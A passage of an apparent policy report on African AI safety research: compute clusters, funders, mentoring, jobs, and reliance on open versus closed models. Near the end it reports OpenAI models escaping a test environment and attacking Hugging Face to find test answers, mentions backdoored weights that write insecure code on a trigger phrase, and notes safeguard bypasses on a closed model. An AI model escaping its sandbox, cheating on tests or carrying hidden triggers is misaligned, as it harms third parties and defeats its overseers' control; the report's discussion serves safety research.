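Cassava also began hosting Nvidia's open Nemotron models in October, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. This could serve researchers who need only a model's text output and want their data to stay in Africa.

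#### Clusters for universities

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing is more useful to a researcher without money, because it offers free or subsidised access to universities and research institutions across Africa. Its GPUs are the 36 V100s in the Lengau cluster, which could handle many of the small fine-tuning and interpretability experiments described earlier. Researchers have to apply through an institution, so it doesn't much help a self-taught programmer or a small non-profit.

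The African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town should offer newer machines. The university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026), published in March, set a 12-month target for opening the cluster. The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300, from at least five institutions, by the end of the third. Thwani reported that in June the organisers were still working out the design and access rules.

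Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare a job offline, submit it when they're online and collect the results later, so a dropped connection won't end the run. The university is also hiring four technical staff and plans training workshops, which addresses one of Korir and colleagues' main complaints about hardware projects.

IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* puts the funding at 8.37 million Canadian dollars over three years, or about US$6 million. At US$1.35 an hour, that is enough to rent roughly 170 A100s around the clock for those three years. The university hasn't said how many GPUs it will buy, so nobody can yet tell whether building is cheaper than renting. The money has to pay for more than chips, and renting wouldn't leave the university with storage, experienced staff or a machine it could still use in the fourth year.

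Safety researchers have a good chance of getting time on the cluster. The University of Cape Town lists AI safety research among the cluster's purposes, and the university's safety hub has the same funders as the cluster. But 300 places are few for a whole continent, and the organisers have not settled how to share them. At the workshop, the statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy listed several meanings of fairness, including equal shares, equal waiting times and equal access for each institution, and warned that they can conflict. For example, if five universities get the same number of hours, each researcher at the university with the fewest users gets more time than researchers elsewhere.

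#### Promises and waiting lists

UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (December 2025) says that the organisation was setting up "AI Compute Nodes" for start-ups, universities and creators, to run on renewable energy where possible. It gives no number of GPUs, price or application process. It says the nodes will cut operating costs by up to $600,000 a year, but this is impossible to check without a capacity figure.

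The AI Skills and Compute Africa (AISCA) Foundation in Kigali started with Cassava's money and relies on Cassava for computing, according to tech.africa's *AISCA Foundation launches in Kigali to back African AI with compute grants*. It hopes to give compute grants to 25,000 innovators and support 10,000 researchers, according to TechTrendsKE's *New AI Skills and Compute Africa Foundation Launches in Kigali* (2026). So far, AISCA has a waiting list of 306 entries from 22 countries. It promised a first group in 2026, in Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Rwanda.

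The target is more realistic than it seems. If all 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town were shared among 35,000 people, each person would get 1.4 GPU-hours a day, or about 500 a year, which is plenty for small experiments. But paying customers already use all of those GPUs, so AISCA's grants will depend on Cassava buying more or setting some aside for them.

Other announcements are further from helping anyone. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a planned 500-megawatt site near Casablanca. The site could power up to 200,000 GPUs if, as Cassava's executive estimated, 40,000 need at least 100 megawatts. In September, Cassava and Vodafone launched a service in Egypt for government bodies and businesses, but not specifically for researchers, according to *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026).

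Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but by May 2026 talks had stalled over requests for guaranteed payments, according to *The grid inside the grid* (Awonusi, 2026). Awonusi argues that governments should make local access to computing a condition of deals like this. That would take little extra effort, because a government already negotiates over land and electricity, and it could reserve a few GPUs for universities before the company sells the rest.

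#### Donated credits

Cloud credits can give a researcher compute sooner than a new building can. Microsoft has advertised an open call that offers Microsoft and Google cloud credits to non-profits, universities, start-ups and others working in the public interest. Organisations outside Africa may also apply if they have African partners. An independent student would have to join an eligible organisation first.

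Some of the other schemes serve start-ups better than researchers. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) advertises a six-week programme with GPU capacity for ten start-ups. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which UNDP runs with Italy, accepted research teams from 14 countries for its accelerator, but the accelerator was due to end in March 2026, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators*.

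Tsado and Lee think compute credits have several drawbacks. African users often wait for newer GPUs until American users have finished, some credits go to people who never use them, and strong researchers use theirs up within months. Local staff also miss the chance to learn how to run a cluster. Tsado and Lee would prefer that donors buy GPUs and install them in Africa. They estimate that $1 million of credits supports ten start-ups for two years at five hours a day each, while $1 million of hardware supports fifteen for at least five years at ten hours a day.

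Cheaper rental undermines that comparison. Fifteen start-ups at ten hours a day for five years need about 274,000 GPU-hours, which would now cost $370,000 to rent at $1.35 an hour. Buying would still be cheaper if Tsado and Lee meant machines with eight GPUs each, because renting those for the same hours would cost about $3 million. The case for local hardware also rests on skills and control over data, which rental prices don't reflect.

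Small safety experiments need much less compute than any of these schemes would supply. A university or local safety group with a working bank card could buy GPU time and share it among students who can't pay online themselves. It would have to cap each student's spending. At 22 cents an hour, $10,000 would give about 450 students 100 hours each on a 24 GB GPU, for less than half the planned cost of one Cape Town fellow. For more ambitious work, the same $10,000 would pay for only two training runs the size of InkubaLM's, or about a week on the eight B300s that ran Kimi K3.

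## Who pays, mentors and employs African safety researchers?

Researchers who want to stay in the field need a salary, even when model weights are free. Ten thousand dollars buys a lot of GPU time, but it would cover one Cape Town fellow's stipend for little more than three months. Nearly all the money so far has come from foreign governments and philanthropists, and much of their spending on AI in Africa is for development, with safety as a small part.

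### Where the money comes from

The largest public source of funding is AI for Development (AI4D), which Britain and Canada fund together. It grew out of a partnership worth 20 million Canadian dollars that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Swedish aid agency launched in 2020, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. Published totals for the current programme differ because it kept growing. Britain and Canada announced £38 million at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to AI4D. By April 2025 the total was £63.6 million for 2024 to 2029, including £53 million from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025).

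That is about $83 million over five years for Africa and Asia together, and most of it goes to areas such as farming, health and national AI policy. The programme had 12 university laboratories in 11 African countries by early 2025. Its main safety project is the hub at the University of Cape Town, which the UK government described as the programme's second laboratory in South Africa.

Philanthropists who specialise in AI safety have far more money, but little of it seems to reach Africa. The biggest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave about $400 million in 226 AI safety grants in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The average grant was therefore about $1.8 million. Coefficient Giving gave AI Safety South Africa $117,000 for general support. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a general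 support grant of $1,647,005 to a centre in London, 14 times as much. London rents and salaries explain only part of the gap.

AI Safety South Africa has done better with funders than most African groups. It won $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 for research on evaluation methods. For the Cape Town fellowship, it had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The pledge required the organisers to raise $35,000 from other sources. They were $5,000 short but expected the foundation to waive the condition. At that point they could afford six fellows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and ten fellows took part.

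Dividing each sum by the fellowship's stipend of about $3,140 a month gives an idea of scale:

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Months of one stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | AI Safety South Africa's evaluation research | $134,000 | 43 |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety South Africa's general costs | $117,000 | 37 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Cape Town fellowship | $100,000 | 32 |
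| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Cape Town fellowship | $30,000 | 10 |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | Africa AI Safety Prize | $10,000 | 3 |

The first two grants together would pay one person for less than seven years, with nothing left for rent, managers or computing.

AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* is even smaller. It invited entries by 3 May 2026 in two tracks, one on monitoring AI harms in communities and the other on safety evaluations suited to African conditions. A prize can reward completed work or give a team a reason to finish, but it can't support people while they learn, and entrants who don't win go unpaid.

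#### Grants in 2026

Other African groups were still looking for their first grant in 2026. In early January, AI Safety Nigeria was asking for $2,500 to run its monthly training and had raised nothing with 28 days left, according to Manifund's *Learn & Launch*. Later in the year Alex Hakuzimana, a health economist who has advised several African governments, asked for $27,800 to spend six months setting up a centre for African AI risk. Hakuzimana had so far paid for the work from family savings, according to Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance*. Without a grant, Hakuzimana expected to divide the time between the centre and consulting, and to deliver everything six to twelve months late.

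That budget includes $2,000 for one conference in New York, which Hakuzimana called the most important chance of the year to meet funders. The expense makes sense because Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, and Manifund lets chosen individuals award some of its money, which is quick but favours people they have heard of. One such Manifund grant gave $143,000 in August 2023 to Timaeus, then a new research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. A first grant about the size of AI Safety South Africa's can therefore lead to much more funding, but someone with money to give has to notice the group first.

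Development funders also made grants in 2026 for work close to AI safety. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records a $50,000 grant in February to a Nairobi organisation for one month's work on coordinating responsible AI in health, farming, education and other areas. "Responsible AI" can include safety testing, but the grant's published purpose doesn't mention any.

#### African public money

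No African government seems to give grants specifically for AI safety research. Governments support it indirectly, through university salaries, South Africa's national computing centre and the work of Kenyan officials who wrote test tasks for the international network. Early-career researchers have trouble getting general research grants. In Nigeria, the larger national fund is aimed at more senior researchers, and its grants are worth at most about £25,000 over three years.

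African public money can help a foreign-trained scientist build a research centre. The neuroscientist Mahmoud Bukar Maina trained in Britain and in 2021 founded a research and training centre in Yobe, in northern Nigeria, with support from the state government, the state university and a British-based charity. It trains scientists from across the region. The centre works on biology, so it is only a model for what a safety centre might look like.

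### Money, time and knowing what is possible

An instructor who taught computing to life scientists in Malawi and Nigeria in 2025 and 2026 described three things that held students back, the first of which was money. Early-career researchers earned less than $200 a month, bought their own research materials and used second-hand computers. At that income, running the 15,000-answer safety test on a leading closed model would cost about two months' pay. A hundred hours on a small rented GPU would cost a tenth of a month's pay, which is affordable but still a strain.

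The second barrier was lack of time. Learning to program takes months of spare evenings, which people don't have if they are working to support themselves and pay for their own experiments. An open model saves these students the licence fee, but they still need time to learn.

The instructor thought the third obstacle, awareness, mattered most. Many students did not know that AI models could write analysis code, and they saw programming as something people learned abroad. The teaching was partly to blame. In one class, the instructor tried to train a model that tracks animals in video, and the laptop crashed. The next time, the instructor used an AI model to write a script that needed much less computing power, and the students adapted it to their own research questions.

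An organiser in Ibadan described the same gap in AI safety. Most people who joined the Nigerian study groups had never come across the ideas, and they kept asking why nobody had brought the subject to them. The organiser also wrote that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That count looks too low, since the Global Center on AI Governance alone has a team of 13, although much of its work is on wider policy and rights questions.

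These accounts may not all apply to other students. The instructor taught biologists who had signed up for a handful of courses, whereas a computer science student in Cape Town or Nairobi probably already knows that a model can write code. The instructor also discloses having co-founded an organisation that offers this kind of training. The complaint about money has better support. In a small study published in 2017, young scientists at a pan-African workshop told Kumwenda and colleagues that they lacked money, mentors, and research and writing skills. The Condor Camp participants also grew more worried about funding. None of these groups was a random sample, so they can show that the problem is common but not how many students have it.

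### What the job figures count

The best recent numbers on AI jobs come from GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026), which the consultancy Smartech Global prepared in March. The report sorts 9,937 African job advertisements from late 2025 and early 2026 into seven groups by keyword. "Governance, Ethics & Safety" accounted for 1,344 advertisements (13.5%) and "Evaluation & Quality Assurance" for 1,407 (14.2%).

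Both groups include jobs outside AI safety. The first covers policy, regulation, risk assessment, data privacy and ethical review, so it would include a bank's advertisement for someone to keep its AI within privacy law. The second covers any testing of models, including checks that a company's chatbot gives the right opening hours. Some of these jobs would suit a person trained in safety evaluations, but red-teaming, interpretability and research on dangerous abilities have no separate group, and the combined total of 2,751 is at best a very loose upper limit on AI safety jobs. South Africa, Morocco, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya had almost two-thirds of all the advertisements, so a graduate elsewhere in Africa has even fewer to choose from.

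The mapping also suggests that Africa has too few people who can test models. Evaluation made up 14.2% of the advertisements but only 0.63% (about 170) of 27,349 African software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison, because the researchers counted a project as African only if its description contained a clue such as a city, a country or an African language. This rule would easily include a Swahili translation tool but might miss a general evaluation tool by a programmer in Nairobi. It makes language projects (64% of the total) look more common than they are, and evaluation projects rarer. Companies also tend to keep their tests private, so the count would miss them.

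Experts' opinions pointed the same way, but there were not many experts. The researchers sent 666 emails to 333 contacts and based the survey results on 11 responses. They scored each skill with this formula:

priority = importance × (6 − availability)

Both ratings run from 1 to 5, so a skill that is very important (5) and scarce (2) scores 20 out of a possible 25. Evaluation was the only skill rated as a high-priority gap for the whole continent. The regional results are much less reliable, since only one listed contributor is from Central Africa, an innovation hub in Chad.

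GSMA recommends training 20,000 people in evaluation and AI safety by 2030, more than seven times the number of job advertisements in the two relevant groups. More jobs will appear by then, and employers don't advertise every job, but training on that scale could leave thousands of people unable to find the work they trained for.

### Employers and supervisors

The organisations that hire for safety in Africa are small and share a few donors. The Global Center on AI Governance counts the Cape Town hub as its third major project with British and Canadian money from AI4D, after an observatory on responsible AI and the global index. If AI4D isn't renewed in 2029, all three will need a new funder at once. Such funding can be disrupted, as when the US government restructured its aid agency, USAID, which had helped to pay for one of AI4D's computing projects.

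More than 1,000 people answered the center's open call for researchers to gather data for its index, but the network that did the work had only about 150 members worldwide. Others find work with organisations abroad. AI Safety South Africa says it has helped at least ten people make major career moves into the field. Its examples include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation based in London, and a fellow at MATS, an American mentoring programme.

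Students need a thesis supervisor before they need an employer, and universities normally require one from their own staff. Africa has only about 236 researchers per million people, compared with a world average of around 1,500, and very few of them work on AI safety. The University of Cape Town and Stellenbosch University have people who do, and Cecil Abungu has supervised a student at Strathmore in Nairobi. At most other universities, a student is unlikely to find a supervisor who works on AI safety.

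Mentors from abroad fill part of the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors for the Cape Town fellowship, all from institutions outside Africa. Eight was plenty for ten fellows, but at the same ratio the 1,000 or so applicants would have needed 800. Even a small monthly programme can run short of mentors, and AI Safety Nigeria listed their limited availability among its main risks.

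A student could have both a local mentor and a foreign one. A lecturer in machine learning who has never worked on safety can still judge whether an experiment is sound, and a safety researcher in Toronto can say over a video call whether the research question is worth asking. AI4D's laboratories have put people who could be the local mentor in 11 countries. The foreign mentor would need to give only an hour or two a month, but the arrangement depends on that person continuing to turn up.

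Courses can also produce African mentors. Three visitors taught a machine-learning course at an agricultural university in Malawi in March 2025, then spent a year tutoring the most eager students. In 2026 those students taught the course on their own. This is only one case, but the year of tutoring probably mattered more than the course.

### Visas and emigration

In its essay on open-access AI, Brookings argued that visas and travel costs keep African researchers out of the networks where people exchange results, but it gave no figures. Hakuzimana's $2,000 trip would take ten months' income for a researcher earning $200 a month. A visa refusal can waste part of that money and make the researcher miss the meeting with a funder or future supervisor that was the reason to go. Placements are harder to arrange than conference trips because they last for months and may require permission to work.

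Remote internships don't require interns to cross a border. Respondents in West and East Africa rated them 4.5 out of 5 in GSMA's survey, compared with 3 in Southern Africa, though each average comes from very few people. In safety work, they suit evaluation better than most other tasks, because a person can write and run tests from anywhere with a decent internet connection. They don't replace the informal contacts people make in person.

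Nobody has published a count of how many African safety researchers leave. GSMA's evidence consists mainly of interviews. One participant complained that Europe and the Americas were "stealing our talent" with well-paid doctoral places. Another said the Egyptian market has too many juniors and too few experienced people, because the experienced ones move to Europe or the Gulf or work remotely for companies there. Of the 11 survey respondents, five named weak links between universities and industry as the main barrier, four named lack of funding for learners, and one named emigration. Each person could pick only one barrier, so the other ten may also have considered emigration important.

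By 2035, GSMA wants governments to keep or reconnect with at least 25% of the African AI professionals who work abroad. Without a count of these professionals, a government can't tell whether it has met that target.

Researchers who move abroad can keep working for groups at home, as Abungu does for ILINA, so their leaving isn't always a loss. The damage is greatest when a senior person leaves and stops supervising anyone at home. A researcher who stays in Accra but works remotely for a company elsewhere may have the same effect, because her working hours go to that company even though she spends her salary in Ghana.

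### Asking development funders to pay for safety

Money for AI safety is short, so a Brookings essay suggests that safety researchers in Africa seek funding from AI projects that already have it. AI money there goes to health, education and farming because funders and governments care about them. Researchers could show how a safety failure would damage one of these projects, then ask for part of its budget. The essay draws on framing theory, which holds that people take more interest in a problem once they see how it relates to something they value. In its example, false information from a model used in an education project harms students' learning and the reputation of the organisation running the project.

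AI4D has a project well suited to this approach. The health projects it supported, most of them chatbots on sexual and reproductive health, reached 1,100 people in the year to April 2025. The FCDO review describes plans to use their lessons to build a single assistant that could spread quickly to several countries. If that assistant gives dangerous advice when a woman asks in Hausa about bleeding in pregnancy, the fault will spread with it. The 15,000-answer safety test costs about $1,100 on an open model, including translation. A health project can cover that far more easily than a student can alone.

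Besides money, such a deal would give the researcher access to nurses who can judge the answers, records of what real users ask, and a project that has reason to fix whatever the test finds. Funders also seem open to this kind of work. AI4D already pays for the Cape Town hub, and in July 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large safety funder, invited proposals on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, with particular attention to the global poor (*Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, 2026).

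Researchers would have to explain carefully what kind of evaluation they were offering, because to a development agency the word usually means finding out whether a project helped people. According to IDRC, AI4D's funders have joined Google.org and the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel in an alliance worth more than 5 million Canadian dollars to do that kind of evaluation. A chatbot could pass one by improving the average patient's knowledge, even if it gave lethal advice to one patient in a thousand.

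#### What this money might leave out

Researchers risk studying only what development agencies will pay for. AI4D judges its success partly by how many innovations it brings to scale and how many people they reach. A study of whether AI agents hide their intentions from their operators would not add to the number of people reached, however important its result. AI4D's other main measure is the number of countries that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. AI4D funds that index, and its grantees have helped draft several of the national strategies that could raise a country's score. These measures give a laboratory more reason to help write a national strategy than to look for a dangerous flaw in a model.

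The subjects AI4D's safety partners have chosen so far are consistent with this worry. The Cape Town hub's early work concentrated on harms to women and girls, and both tracks of the Africa AI Safety Prize were about local harms and deployment. But the funding may not have determined these choices. Orembo and others have argued that such harms are the most urgent in Africa, and researchers who agree would have chosen them anyway.

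Development budgets could reasonably fund work on some severe risks. A health agency has good reason to ask whether an AI medical assistant would also help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and a team that has learned to test for bad advice in Hausa has most of the skills needed to find out. Work on loss of human control over advanced AI is much harder to justify to these funders, because that risk doesn't threaten the budget of any clinic or school this year.

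A safety test may also lack independence when the project team pays for it, because the team may hope for a reassuring answer and the researcher may want to be hired again. The donor could pay the researcher directly and require publication of the results, which would cost no more.

Safety funders have preferences too. The UK institute's $134,000 was for the science of evaluations, and the Cooperative AI Foundation wanted research on its own themes, including the gradual loss of human influence to AI. The fellowship also had a "wildcard" track for other subjects, if someone would fund them. Of the four sums that AI Safety South Africa listed, only Open Philanthropy's $117,000, enough to pay three people for about a year, was general support, which the group could spend on questions that no health ministry or foreign institute had raised.

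## Does relying on open models leave African researchers dependent on others?

African safety researchers depend on model developers as well as funders. They did not train most of the open models they study, and they can't make a company in California or Hangzhou release another. But nobody can take back a model they have already downloaded, so their access is more secure than that of people who use closed models.

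The case for worrying comes from the Brookings essay on open-access AI, which argues in three steps:

1. Developers decide alone which parts of a model to share, and with whom.
2. Governments increasingly see AI as a source of national power, so they may stop developers from sharing.
3. Researchers who rely on shared models therefore depend on both, which limits what they can contribute to AI safety.

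The evidence for the first step includes an interview with Sienka Dounia, an alignment researcher at ILINA who has faced scepticism when asking for access to models. The essay also cites OpenAI and the French company Mistral as firms that became less open. The second step relies mostly on a US export rule from January 2025.

Brookings counts API access as "open-access AI" along with downloadable weights. The argument is much stronger for the first than for the second:

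| What the researcher uses | Who abroad can end access | What the researcher can do then |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on a local machine | Nobody | Carry on |
| Downloaded weights on a rented foreign GPU | The GPU company or its government | Move a copy to another machine |
| An open model through a hosting firm | The host or its government | Change host or download the weights |
| A closed model through its developer | The developer or its government | Start again with another model |

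### Have developers become less open?

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button", because anyone can copy them and pass them on indefinitely. They are concerned about misuse, but the same fact protects a student whose thesis depends on one model. Vota (2026) points out in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* that people who own a copy risk missing the next upgrade rather than losing what they already use, which is a slower problem that they can plan for.

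An end to all open releases would become a serious problem for African researchers. The best open model is currently about three months behind the best closed ones, so if closed models kept improving at the same pace, the gap would grow to 15 months after a year. Students could still learn to fine-tune and evaluate models, but their findings would apply less and less to the models other people were using.

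Developers have so far kept releasing open models. Both companies that Brookings cited as retreating from openness have since published large ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and The Next Web reported that Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights, in late October 2026. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Meta had one of the best open models in early 2025 but has since lost ground, and the researcher Sebastian Raschka now rates Ergo as the best American open model.

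Most of the leading American companies do not release the weights of their strongest models. Google releases its Gemma models but not Gemini, OpenAI has released no open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic sells only access to Claude.

Developers decide alone, as Brookings said, but a researcher who can choose among American, Chinese and French suppliers is less exposed to those decisions than one who relies on a single company. Brookings expected national rivalry to make countries share less, but it has also given them a reason to share more. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon promotes Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Özcan and colleagues cite a White House adviser who in 2025 seemed to favour American leadership in open models.

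### Can governments cut off access?

The export rule that Brookings cites, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African. Brookings feared that African governments would struggle to qualify for licences, partly because they lack safeguards against chemical and biological threats and buy so much Chinese technology.

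The rule would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open model. As the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, it exempted models with widely available weights, and also any closed model weaker than the best open one. Most models that African researchers use would have been far below the threshold anyway. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes:

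6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 1/140 of the threshold. The rule might have prevented an African data centre from hosting an American model with unpublished weights, but researchers could not have downloaded such a model anyway.

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the main compliance date as 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department sent a new rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March. Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026) adds that the department announced no replacement. At the end of June, Mayer Brown's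 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the old rule as one that the government had chosen not to enforce, which is easier to reverse than a repeal.

#### Eighteen days in June

The government then restricted closed models in a way Brookings had not described. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Fable or the related Mythos model, including foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, the order followed reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

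On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the first of these partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The directive lasted only 18 days, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models remained available. Still, a student in Nairobi halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 would have had to wait without knowing how long, or start again on another model. With downloaded weights, the student could have continued the experiment.

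The department's legal claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export may matter more than the delay. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. An Anthropic customer sued, and Congress was already considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. If the claim stands, the government could do the same to any American AI service.

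Brookings' second step therefore fits closed models better than open ones. A government could still forbid a developer from publishing new weights, or pressure the websites that distribute them to block some countries. African universities could prepare for that by keeping their own copies. A 20-terabyte disk would hold 14 models the size of Kimi K3, one of the largest, or more than a thousand with 8 billion weights. Students could also copy a model over the campus network instead of spending several hours downloading it.

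### Relying on Chinese models

The best open model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and African researchers already use Chinese models for much of their work. For example, Qwen helped grade the Zindi attack contest. In an interview for *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* (Njaaga, 2026), Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, argues that open weights let African teams host systems locally, protect sensitive data and fine-tune models for their own purposes. Nderu would use Chinese models as "scaffolding" for training researchers and building datasets and language benchmarks until African institutions can produce systems that they own and govern.

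The success of Nderu's plan depends on how people use the models. A university that only installs each new Qwen model will still need the next release in ten years. If it also builds a Kikuyu test set and trains people to adapt models, it can still use the test set and the skills if it switches to another supplier.

Njaaga's example of a product is less convincing. A Kenyan company used Atoms, a system from the Chinese firm DeepWisdom, to build Yotu Health, an app that tracks blood sugar and medication. If Atoms runs on DeepWisdom's servers, the Kenyan company now depends on a Chinese service instead of an American one. Njaaga also quotes DeepWisdom's founder, who has an interest in selling Atoms, on the benefits of open models.

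In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agreed, an African laboratory with an American government contract might have to redo its experiments on other models.

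The security objection is strongest for people who use a Chinese company's API, since downloaded weights can run on a server with no internet connection. Nderu also wants governments to examine carefully whether open technology protects data, which makes sense because the software around a model can leak data even if the weights cannot.

A developer could also hide a behavior in the weights, for example by training a model to write secure code except when a certain phrase appears. Ordinary testing would probably miss it. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town said at a panel in February 2026 that anyone can examine a model's weights, but "it's really difficult to tell what's actually happening in there" (Digital Watch, *Toward Collective Action*, 2026). American and French weights are just as hard to interpret. Safety researchers can study this problem, but they need the weights to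 do it properly.

Political control of content is more predictable. Özcan and colleagues note that China's rules for generative AI focus heavily on it. A researcher who counts a Chinese model's refusals in Swahili should therefore separate harmful requests from politically sensitive ones, or the count may reflect Chinese censorship as well as safety.

Running the same test on models from at least two countries would reduce most of these problems. It adds only a few dollars to the student's budget, and a result that holds for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral's models does not depend on continued access to any one of them.

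### What would sovereignty take?

Much of the discussion at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba was about sovereignty. *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) describes a workshop there where participants complained that most sovereignty efforts aim only at control over data. They wanted Africans to also control computing and storage, knowledge production, policy and funding, and for communities to receive direct economic benefits.

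By that standard, an open model supplies only a small part of what sovereignty requires. For example, a team in Kampala that tests a health chatbot in Luganda using downloaded weights controls the model it studies. But a funder in London may still choose the research question, the GPU may be in Virginia, and editors at a journal in the United States may decide whether the result is interesting. The people whose questions were used in the test may get nothing in return.

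The participants disagreed about how to become less dependent on others. Some pointed to China and India, which seem to have escaped the influence of their colonial past in technology. Others replied that governments there had invested heavily in AI while sometimes disregarding harm to people and the environment. They wanted Africans to have time to build on community values instead of measuring themselves against Asia. Another proposal was to have African businesses and investors help fund the work, so that less of the money comes from the West.

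Nigatu thinks that collecting data in African languages without involving the people who speak them is "borderline theatrical". The workshop identified relationships, cultural expression and communal life as African values that AI research should reflect. An evaluator could test for one of these by checking whether a medical chatbot assumes that patients decide alone in places where families usually decide together. A translated American benchmark would be unlikely to include that test.

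Data standards can also exclude African work. Nigatu reports that Chris Emezue's African AI Atlas found 7.5 times more African data by searching beyond the usual repositories. Some of this data did not meet standards designed for places with steady power and good internet. Safety researchers could search it for examples of how people actually write, but would need to check consent and quality first.

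Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, went further at the February panel, calling dependence itself one of the harms AI could do to Africa. He also told African countries to stop competing over data centres and pool their efforts. Vota similarly recommends that governments buy cheap devices together and share open models and language data, because one country has little influence over Nvidia or American export policy.

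Vota accepts that no African country is likely to train a frontier model this decade and thinks trying would be a mistake. Owning smaller models, test sets and local deployments is cheaper, and they determine whether a tool is useful to a nurse. That advice suits safety researchers too, but it doesn't settle how much they can learn about the most advanced systems without access to them.

### What can open models not show?

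In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Ergo about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has probably narrowed since then, although the methods differ.

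Few African researchers can run the model on which the three-month figure is based. The earlier Kimi K3 already needed eight of the largest GPUs. A student with a laptop works on a much smaller model, which is more than three months behind. Raschka's estimate also leaves out the stronger models that developers have not released.

Whether this matters depends on the research question. If the chatbot under study runs on open weights, there is no gap. Research methods also carry over well to other models. For example, a better way to tell refusals from misunderstandings in Hausa should work on any model's answers.

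Findings about behaviour carry over less reliably from open models to closed ones. If five open models from different developers all refuse less often in Yoruba than in English, a closed model may well do the same, since developers use similar methods and have little Yoruba text. But the closed model may have had more safety training in Yoruba, and in Kundu's study of cooperation the only exceptions to the pattern were closed models.

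A small check on a closed model costs about $10. If the student sends 200 prompts to Fable 5.2, with 300 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens each, including reasoning, the input costs $0.48 and the output $9.60. Two hundred answers give an estimate of the refusal rate to within about seven percentage points, so the check would reveal only a large difference.

Some findings about open models do not apply to closed models at all. An interpretability researcher who finds the pattern for refusal at layer 14 of Gemma learns nothing about where it is in Claude. A company may also use separate software to block dangerous requests before they reach its model, and researchers cannot learn how well that software works by studying an open model.

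Experiments on weaker models may also miss abilities that only the strongest ones have. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). They were looking for the answers to the hacking test OpenAI had set them. A researcher with a small open model could have studied cheating in general but could not have measured the risk from those two models.

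The gap also works as a warning period. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, people may be able to download a model with the same ability in three to seven months. African evaluators who can test closed models now would know which dangerous abilities to prepare for.

### How could African evaluators reach closed models?

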